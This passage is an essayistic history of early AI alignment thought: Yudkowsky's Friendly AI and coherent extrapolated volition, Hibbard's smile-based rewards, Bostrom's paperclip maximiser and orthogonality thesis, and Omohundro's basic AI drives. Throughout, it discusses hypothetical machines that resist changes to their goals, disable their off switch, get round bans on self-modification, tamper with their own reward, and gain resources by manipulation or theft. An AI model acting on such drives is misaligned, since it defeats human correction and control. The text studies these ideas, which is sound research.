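In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the contingency plan at nearly book length. He defined friendliness by how the machine behaves and did not require it to have human friendship instincts. He also ruled out safeguards that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because an AI that kept improving would outgrow both.

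In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the machine's top goal, or supergoal, and the only one it pursues for its own sake. All its other goals, such as learning, improving its own code and staying switched on, are subgoals that it pursues only because it predicts they will serve Friendliness. A subgoal loses its value once it stops serving Friendliness. Yudkowsky was trying to prevent the mistake that Bostrom described a year later, in which a subgoal takes the place of the supergoal.

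The top goal does not list what to do in each situation. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer people to die in accidents, but each believes its own side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side led to fewer accidents and direct the cars there. Its programmers would have to give it the aim of reducing deaths, but they would not have to tell it which side was safer.

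The most original part of the design was that the machine would treat its stated goal as a hypothesis about what its makers were trying to describe. Whatever the programmers told it about Friendliness would be evidence, which might be mistaken or incomplete, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. Yudkowsky called this "external reference semantics". An ordinary utility maximiser, by contrast, has no standard by which its utility function could be wrong. It will normally resist any change to that function, because the change would lead it to do worse by the current one.

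In Wiener's bottle factory example, a program whose utility function is the number of bottles has no reason to stop when the owner tells it to. A program built on Yudkowsky's plan would treat the original instruction as evidence of what the owner wanted. His later order to stop is better evidence, so the program would stop.

The machine would also examine why its programmers had told it what they did. If a programmer had made a statement only because they typed the wrong word, the machine would have a reason to discount it. It could discount a programmer's prejudices in the same way, using the principles by which people choose between moral views, such as consistency and lack of bias. Yudkowsky hoped that a perfect design would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was.

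Yudkowsky discussed a case much like Bostrom's giant calculating device, in which a machine has to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. He argued that everyone who hears this story can tell that the machine's behaviour is unfriendly, and that a machine which fully understood how people make such judgements might not need special safeguards. But the machine must also act on those judgements. External reference semantics was supposed to ensure this, but it works only if the machine correctly understands what the phrase "what my makers meant" refers to, and its makers have to supply that understanding too.

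In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, complained that Yudkowsky's guidelines left words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined. He added that the book's full definition of friendliness required the machine to separate what all human minds share from what varies between them. Only a superintelligence could do that, so something else would have to guide the machine while it was still learning. Yudkowsky (2003) called the book "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would refer only to things in the physical world, the information reaching the machine's senses, and computations the machine knew how to perform.

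Three years later, he had abandoned nearly all of it. In an email of June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could not think of any positive proposal in the book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result in probability theory that he had rederived, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. His homepage, which Tiiba quoted on LessWrong, advised readers to treat anything dated 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

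### Optimisation processes

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated the decisive change to late 2002. He had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites, since evolution is blind and people plan ahead. He was also trying to write a science fiction story about a device that neither evolved nor thought, but used a physical effect to make a chosen event, C, happen. If C had to happen, then so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. The results would look planned even though nobody had designed them.

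Yudkowsky saw that all three examples were optimisation processes, which steer the future into a narrow set of outcomes whether or not they resemble minds. He now pictured an AI, like the device in the story, as machinery that steers towards whatever its utility function scores highest. With a different function, the same machinery would steer towards a different future, and no part of it would check whether that future was worth having. People who hear that a machine has a goal tend to imagine someone who wants something, and who might reconsider or realise that the programmers had meant something else, though nobody would expect this of the device.

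He then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. He thought that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

Yudkowsky recalled recommending Friendly AI in 2001 "just to be sure", when he did not know whether a superintelligence could have a pointless goal. But in the book he published that year, he wrote that the harm from failure could be arbitrarily large and that the future of humanity was at stake. His memory may exaggerate how complacent he had been, but he also recalled acknowledging the danger for some time before it felt real to him. The surviving messages are consistent with the date he gave for his change of view. He held his earlier view in December 1998, and by May 2003 he was writing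 that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem is people doing it by accident.

The change meant that he stopped planning to write code and started saying he was not ready. He found this hard because other people who wanted to build AGI respected working programs and had little regard for someone still trying to understand the problem.

The idea of an optimisation process shows that a capable machine could pursue almost any aim. To conclude that most designs would kill everyone, Yudkowsky also had to believe that only a small fraction of possible aims are compatible with human life, and that a machine with some other aim would have the power to achieve it.

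### Hibbard and the smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected rules like Asimov's because rules are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to shape the machine's motives through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into a more intelligent machine as its source of reward, and that machine would learn to predict what would make people happy and act accordingly.

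Hibbard himself recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, since that would raise the average. He wanted machines to value each person as a mother values each of her children, and to have no interests of their own. He also expected voters to support laws requiring machines to be built this way, as they support safety rules for cars.

In a draft of his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the recogniser gave a microscopic picture of a smile the same score as a smiling person, a powerful machine could get far more reward by making such pictures. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this story contradicts itself, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

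Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in *Magical Categories* (2008). He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a human smile from a tiny molecular picture of a smiley face. Even a simple program can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels. But the pixels don't show whether a photograph is a good example of a smile, so the machine must get its criterion for sorting them from somewhere else.

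Suppose we train a machine on three smiles labelled "plus" and various frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled "minus". We then show it eleven new items, including a smile, two galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. There are 2^11, or 2,048, ways to sort these into plus and minus, and the training labels do not logically rule out any of them. How the machine sorts them depends on how it generalises, and a more intelligent machine will not necessarily sort them the way we intended.

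Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story, and it may be a legend, but neural networks do fail in this way.

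Hibbard had already revised his plan in 2004. In a June 2006 email, he rejected his original fixed recogniser and said that the machine should keep relearning what happiness is, with people's agreement as a reward (Hibbard 2006). Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine could manufacture tiny speakers that chirped their agreement. Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on what words such as "human" cover, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to match this consensus if rewarded for doing so.

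Yudkowsky also argued that the machine would appear to work while it was weak, because it could then get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it could make molecular smiling faces, its programmers' frowns would be far outweighed by the enormous number of smiles it could make. He added in *Magical Categories* that even a perfect detector of human smiles would not help, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

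Hibbard was largely right about recognition. AI models can now tell a smiley face from a person, and they can usually explain what someone means by asking for human happiness. But part of Yudkowsky's objection remains valid, because a machine can know what people mean and still pursue a different reward.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the difficulty is. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) argues that human values form through fairly simple principles, not very different from those of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. More recently, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, have presented making AI care about human welfare as a problem that researchers know how to solve, at least in outline. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly disputes this.

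### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky presented these ideas to a wider academic readership in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), published in the volume that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited. Yudkowsky focused mainly on errors in how people think about AI, and wrote in the opening line that the greatest danger is that "people conclude too early that they understand it".

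One such error is to assume that every mind works like a human one. Old science fiction magazines showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find human women attractive. The artists had mistaken their own reaction for a property of the women. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake when they assumed that an AI would be resentful, ambitious or naturally kind. Human brains all have much the same design, while "AI" covers an enormous range of possible designs.

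Another error, which Yudkowsky called the "giant cheesecake fallacy," is to assume that an AI will do something because it could. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but anyone predicting that it will must also show that it would want to. Yudkowsky found this error in hopeful forecasts as well as frightening ones.

Yudkowsky then divided failures of Friendly AI into two kinds. In a technical failure, the program doesn't do what its makers think it does, and Hibbard's machine was his example. In a philosophical failure, the makers build what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing. Someone in the late nineteenth century might have programmed an AI to bring about communism, sincerely expecting it to make people happy. The mistake would be to give the machine the goal of communism instead of the happiness it was meant to produce, because the machine would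 then have no reason to change course when communism made people miserable.

Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could supply the yearly probability Posner's method required. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he called the lack of figures a reason for more worry. Without figures, nobody can dismiss the risk as tiny, but their absence is not evidence that the risk is large.

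### Coherent extrapolated volition

The communism example raises the question of which ends an AI should have. Yudkowsky had given his best-known answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that the first superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He did not explain how to build such a system. He thought designing a goal system that did not accidentally kill everyone would be harder than choosing a good goal.

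Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes, one of which contains it. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his decision is box A and his "volition" is box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has not helped him. The full proposal applies the same reasoning to all of humanity. Yudkowsky summed it up in one sentence, in which each clause adds a condition.

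| Clause | What it means |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | Correct people's mistakes about facts, such as where the diamond is. |
| "thought faster" | Allow for what people would prefer after more thought. Someone with an elaborate scheme for reaching a banana might find a simple one after another week. |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Respect people's wishes about their own character. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, so his volition does not include the murder. |
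| "had grown up farther together" | Predict how people would develop in one another's company, not each alone in a padded cell. |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Act where the prediction is reasonably definite. Where it depends on choices people have yet to make, leave the options open. |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Act where people's wishes support one another. |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Count only those desires that people would want the machine to count. |
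| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Let the procedure rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. |

The machine should be more cautious when a prediction is uncertain, when a person's wishes conflict, or when the person would find the predicted wish hard to understand. It should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, the machine should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

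The dispute between the Dexters and the Sinisters over which side of the road to drive on is a case where wishes converge. Suppose 55 per cent of the planet votes for the left, but driving on the right would kill fewer people. Nearly everyone cares more about lives than about their party's position, so nearly everyone would choose to drive on the right if they knew the facts, and most would accept the explanation if they heard it. The machine could follow that shared wish even though it goes against the vote.

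Suppose people must decide whether to stock a lifeless planet with plants and animals. Some think that spreading life is the greatest good. Others think that preventing suffering matters most, and that wild animals suffer a great deal. More knowledge may not resolve their disagreement, because they can agree about all the facts and still disagree about what matters. The machine is then supposed not to act. But inaction leaves the planet empty, which is what the people worried about suffering wanted, so it favours their side.

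### Objections to the proposal

Burden asks how much agreement the proposal requires. Yudkowsky gave no figure, writing only that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Somebody would have to choose how much more a strong preference counts, since the minority would win by 70 to 60 if it counted seven times as much as a weak one, but lose by 50 to 60 if it counted five times as much. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules for agreement within two days because he feared that demanding too much compromise would make the programmers' first version too hard to replace.

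Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful that people would agree if they knew more, because many disputes rest on mistakes of fact, and he thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that predicting further ahead would make agreement harder, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes do. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. Education can give people new wants as well as help them get what they already want, so the AI might end up serving someone whom the original person would not recognise.

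Yudkowsky thought the wishes of everyone alive should count. He imagined advising al-Qaeda terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present beliefs and to consult all of humanity. He thought they would give him the same advice, so he followed it himself.

This can still go badly for a minority. Yudkowsky admitted that 80 per cent of people might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. When a questioner, Christian Rovner, said this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He would allow only a "Last Judge", who would approve or reject the predicted outcome, though a judge from the America of 1800 might well have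 rejected the America of 2000.

It is also unclear whether anyone could carry out the calculation. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky suggested that the machine could predict the wishes of whole populations without modelling individuals in detail. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something. He acknowledged that ruling out conscious simulations could bias the answers, and told readers to ask him again in a year. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

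### Written constitutions

In 2026 developers choose values much more directly. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how its AI model Claude should act and why, and has experimented with training models on documents about the constitution. The company chooses Claude's values, much as Hibbard predicted. In 2003 he told Yudkowsky that corporations and governments would decide the values of the most powerful AIs, which would run on computers costing $5 billion.

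Yudkowsky had dismissed proposals to give an AI a few great moral principles. He argued that such principles make sense only to someone who already has human feelings, and that they leave out most of what people care about. This objection is weaker against a written constitution than it would have been against a list of commandments in 2004, because language models have already learned a great deal about people from human writing. Developers must still get the model to act on what it has learned, including in situations its training did not cover.

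## Arbitrary goals and the paperclip example

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about how to give a superintelligence good goals. Both assumed that it could have bad ones, which many people find hard to believe of anything so intelligent. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives reasons to believe it, in a few pages that Bostrom called a "cartoonish sketch". The paper includes what became the field's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips.

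### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom did not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence need not have humanlike motives.
2. Its top goal could be anything, however trivial.
3. It would resist attempts to change that goal.
4. It might be powerful enough to overcome all opposition.

If these are all true, a mistake in the top goal could be fatal and impossible to correct. Bostrom concluded that the choice of goal was "of the utmost importance". He recommended a goal of friendliness towards all people and probably many animals.

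The claim about motives is as useful to optimists as to pessimists. Bostrom pointed out that people are rarely willing slaves, but that a machine could have serving humanity as its top goal and never wish to revolt. The paperclip example makes it harder to read human motives into the machine. People who hear of a machine seizing power may imagine that it is ambitious or resents its makers, but neither feeling would explain a desire for paperclips.

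The paperclip example shows how arbitrary a goal could be. The machine in Bostrom's 2002 example was solving a mathematical problem, and some people value mathematics for its own sake, but hardly anyone values paperclips that way. The paperclip example does not prove that a mind with such a goal could exist, and Bostrom wrote only that it "seems perfectly possible".

Bostrom said the paperclip machine would resist any change to its goal "with all its might". Since paperclips can be counted, readers can easily see what the machine would lose by accepting a different goal.

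The example is frightening only if the machine is powerful. A weak machine built to make paperclips would be a nuisance, but Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be able to kill, persuade or block anyone who stood in its way. It could then turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. No number of paperclips would be enough, because its goal would be to make as many as possible. Someone can accept the rest of the argument and still doubt that any machine would become so powerful.

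Bostrom also suggested asking a superintelligence to work out what people meant by a request. This would reduce the danger from careless wording, but only if the machine already had the goal of doing what people meant.

### Why a machine would keep its goal

Bostrom used the example of a friend to argue that an agent would resist changes to its top goal. Someone who wants to become a person who would hurt you is not your friend, because a true friend also wants to go on caring about you. More generally, an agent whose top goal is X judges every option by how much X it would produce, so it has a reason not to become an agent that wants Y if that would lead to less X.

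Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips expects to make a billion if it keeps that goal, but only a thousand if its programmers change the goal to making staplers. The machine evaluates the change while it still values only paperclips, so it tries to stop the programmers, even though it would give a future full of staplers a very high score after the change.

Bostrom presented this mainly as good news, since a machine that started out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly. But a machine with a slightly wrong goal would protect that goal too. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem in his 2001 design, in which the machine treats its stated goal as evidence of what its makers meant.

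Bostrom admitted that the argument might not apply to people. Human drives compete with one another and change with circumstances, so people often cannot say what their top goal is and may not have one. The argument applies to a machine with "a clearly identified top goal", and he recommended building machines with such a goal so that they would stay friendly. Developers train today's language models by adjusting billions of numbers inside them and do not write in a top goal, so Bostrom's argument does not show that these models would defend their goals.

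*The Superintelligent Will*, a later paper by Bostrom (2012), listed cases in which even an agent with clear goals might change them. It might adopt a goal of keeping promises so that others would trust it in a bargain. It might want to become compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function if that part would almost never matter and took many resources to store. Bostrom compared some of these changes to the decision to have a child. People who do not much like children now may still decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

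In all these cases, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its present goals. These cases therefore give no general reason to expect a paperclip maker to drift towards human values.

### Who thought of paperclips first

The earliest known mention of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He referred in passing to hostile AIs with only computational intelligence, devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August, and put it on his website at about the same time.

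These dates do not settle the question. Authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have written about paperclips before March. But Yudkowsky did not present the example as new, so he may have used it before. He believes he did, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the earlier message. A search of the Extropians and SL4 archives found nothing before March 2003, but it also missed a February 2004 SL4 message in which Yudkowsky discussed the example, so it could have missed an earlier one.

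Bostrom and Yudkowsky had exchanged emails since at least 1998, so one could have heard the example from the other. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other subjects but credits nobody for the paperclip example. The edit history of an Alignment Forum entry shows that editors first credited Bostrom's paper, then conversations between the two men, and finally Yudkowsky's message. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a philosophy paper from 2025, credits Bostrom.

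### Two lessons from the example

In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design the machine's goals. The machine then pursues the goals they gave it, as Wiener's bottle factory does. AI researchers now call this an outer alignment failure.

According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a system that ended up with a goal nobody chose, although its makers had tried to give it a different one. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure. In his account, the most efficient way to satisfy that goal happens to be making tiny molecular shapes that look like paperclips. The entry calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer" and notes that many readers had assumed somebody told it to make paperclips.

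The two failures need different remedies. If the makers specified the wrong goal, they can try to specify a better one. But that may not help if training can produce a goal other than the one specified. A machine rewarded for helping people might come to value something else that was present whenever it was rewarded, much as the network in the tank story learned to recognise the weather. It could behave just like a helpful machine during training, so the engineers would need some way to find out which goal it had learned.

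Bostrom's paper clearly describes the programmers' mistake. Yudkowsky's March 2003 message is too brief to show which lesson he had in mind, and he did not explain what he meant until many years later.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom named the idea behind the example the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any degree of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The axes of a graph are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, and a point's position along one doesn't determine its position along the other.

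Like Yudkowsky in 2008, Bostrom stressed how alike human minds are compared with the range of possible minds. He noted that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, however different the two may seem. An AI, he argued, might have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the thesis. One of his examples was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The definition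 of reward is separate from the rest of the design, so AIXI could pursue a different goal without becoming any less intelligent. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but Armstrong argued that physically possible agents could have essentially arbitrary goals too.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom separately claimed that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the mere possibility of hostile AI and then proceeding as if they had shown it is likely.

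That complaint is fair, but the thesis can still support a more modest conclusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. If most possible goals would give the system a reason to seek power, then before releasing it we should not be extremely confident that it won't.

### Knowing what is right

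Socrates thought that nobody knowingly does wrong, and the young Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to do what was right once it worked out what that was. If they were correct, a sufficiently intelligent machine would give up making paperclips.

Bostrom drew part of his answer from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom did not think the orthogonality thesis depended on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrode them, or it might never acquire those beliefs.

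Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom argued that a machine could likewise be an excellent planner even if it lacked some other ability it needed to understand morality.

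In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) objected that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they imagine general intelligence like ours, but greater. When they say that it could have any goal, they use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving whatever goal it has. Müller and Cannon argued that a being with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might decide that counting sand was pointless. A system with only the narrower skill might be no more dangerous than a chess program, which plays superbly but has no information about the world outside the board.

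Dung replied in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that a machine may be able to reconsider its goal but have no reason to change it. A superintelligence might write better papers on ethics than any philosopher and still want only paperclips. If it considered adopting a moral goal, it would see that doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. People revise their goals, but Dung pointed out that they do not revise their basic drives to eat and breathe.

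This is a good answer for a machine with one fixed goal, but it is less convincing for a machine with many competing goals, because some of them might give it a reason to revise the others. The comparison with chess has also weakened since 2021, as AI systems have learned to work in many domains. But a system can be good at many tasks, including predicting people, without questioning what it uses those skills for.

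In a summary of the paper, Dung acknowledged that intelligence and moral competence seem connected in people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. But those scientists had human drives and a human upbringing, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a mind without either.

Dung also considered a more ambitious argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström. It assumes that there are objective moral truths and that a superintelligence could discover them. It also assumes moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If these assumptions hold, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Both moral views have considerable support among specialists in the nature of morality. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent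 of them accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent towards internalism.

Dung answered that internalism is a claim about what we should call a moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, but the machine would be no less dangerous.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share values, whatever the designers wanted. But the argument assumes that the AI is a "genuine moral agent". If that means an agent that cares about acting morally, the argument assumes what Dung doubts.

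### Machines that reconsider their goals

Posner also expected intelligent machines to re-evaluate their goals, but he feared what they would decide. MIRI contrasted his rebellious robots with the machines that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which would destroy people by using up the resources they need to live.

Yudkowsky had answered a version of Posner's idea on SL4 in February 2004. Keith Henson, another list member, had suggested that a paperclip machine might start to think about what paperclips are for. It might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, and finally give up on fastening papers and make magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" A machine that wants only paperclips has no reason to look for a better way to keep documents in order, which is what Henson's machine wants.

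The same reply works against Posner if the machine has a single goal. A robot that refuses to take orders from a less intelligent species must already care about something besides its orders, such as its independence or status. But a machine could acquire mixed motives without anyone intending it, especially if it learned from human writing. Bostrom had admitted that his argument for goal preservation might not hold for minds like ours, so it does not rule out Posner's scenario for a machine with mixed motives.

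*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that intelligence could include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, and treats the ability to question goals as worth building. An AI with this ability could object to what its designers asked of it. It might refuse a foolish or wicked order, but it might also refuse a good one, because being able to question goals does not guarantee good judgement about them.

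### Evidence from AI systems

Dung found some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a system to become very good at earning almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as their makers intended, and their skill did not correct the goal. Dung left open whether any choice of reward would work for training a system to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. If only some rewards would work, general ability would limit which goals a machine could have.

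*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that the two are separate in animals. But even if intelligence and values were also linked in AI, the machine's values might serve its own survival and not ours.

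Many people seem to expect intelligence to bring morality with it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett reported nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In two of them, participants rated an AI and then read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read that it had become more intelligent then rated it as more moral, though they also thought it was more dangerous.

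These participants may be partly right about today's systems. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training and say that capable models without it do not show the same agreement. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this pattern because it allows intelligence and good values to go together when developers work to combine them.

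## Why many goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some of a superintelligence's behaviour would be predictable even if it could have almost any goal, because very different goals call for many of the same means. A machine that plays chess and a machine that proves theorems both need energy, and neither can do its job once someone switches it off.

Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on AI that could improve its own software. He presented the argument in September 2007 at the Singularity Institute's conference in San Francisco, which about 1,000 people attended. The accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), lists four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity. He posted a second paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), that November and published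 it in a conference volume in February 2008. Later writers usually cite this second paper. It gives a darker picture because it leaves out creativity, the drive he had hoped might lead machines to music, love or poetry.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", not an urge that a machine feels. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he said that a machine could have goals that override a drive, but that ignoring the drive would have an economic cost for the machine.

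### The six drives

Omohundro's main example was a robot built to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he warned that without very careful design the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

The first drive is self-improvement. A better search algorithm helps the robot in every later game, not just one as a good move does, so improving its own software is unusually valuable. Programmers might try to prevent this by denying the robot access to its code or by making it averse to changing itself. Omohundro thought a capable machine would try to get around either barrier. It could build a second machine to do the forbidden calculations, or add a new layer of software and change only that.

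Omohundro also recognised that self-improvement is dangerous for the machine, because a careless change could permanently alter its goals. He concluded that it would study itself closely before changing anything. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the drive to self-improve. The danger Omohundro described gives that view some support, because a machine that cannot tell whether an improved version would keep its goals has a reason not to build one.

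The second drive is to act rationally, which for Omohundro meant maximising expected utility. He argued for this with what economists call a money pump. Suppose a woman prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a city she prefers. Starting in Chicago, she pays to move to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. She has spent $30 to end up where she began, and her preferences would lead her to repeat the cycle.

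Inconsistent beliefs can be just as costly. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 and collect $1 whether or not it rains. According to a theorem from economics, an agent with no weaknesses of this kind must behave as if maximising expected utility.

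Evolution removes weaknesses in animals' behavior, but only those that matter in situations the animals meet. Omohundro remembered a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. He expected a self-improving machine to look for its weaknesses and remove them before anyone could exploit them.

This is one of the weaker steps in the argument. Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs. Removing them all takes effort that the agent could spend on something else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also questions whether such losses would force every advanced system to become a utility maximiser.

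The third drive is to preserve the utility function, because a machine judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Bostrom had given much the same reason in 2003. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman, who had commented on the paper, with an exception. A machine might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and let its rivals see the change so that they have a reason not to attack it.

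The fourth drive is to avoid counterfeit reward. Rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains have pressed a lever for stimulation and ignored food and sex. A chess robot might do something similar if its goal were to increase the number of wins recorded in its memory, since it could change the number without playing. Omohundro thought the solution was to define the goal as winning actual games, because changing the number would then not help the robot achieve it.

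That solution is hard to apply because a machine learns about actual games only through its sensors and memory. Hibbard (2014) favoured calculating utility from the machine's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. The machine would still need an accurate model, and its makers would have to identify the right things in it.

The fifth drive is self-protection. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces it to the point that a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay switched on, because it can't play when it is off. Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object. Scientific American later printed a version in which a robot told only to fetch coffee disables its off switch so that nothing can stop it.

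The last drive is to acquire resources and use them efficiently. All physical work and computation use space, time, matter and energy, so more of these would help with almost any goal. Most of these resources are beyond Earth, and Omohundro joked that you try to build a chess machine and "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship". His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the Self-Aware Systems website, lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a machine might get resources from others.

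Efficiency means moving resources to wherever they do the most good. If a slightly larger heart would help a body more than slightly smaller lungs would harm it, the heart should grow until the two effects balance. Omohundro thought a machine would divide its memory and computing power in the same way. He also suggested that a weak machine could protect its energy by scrambling it in a way that only that machine could reverse. A stronger machine would then gain more by trading with the weak one than by attacking it.

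### A machine with an off switch

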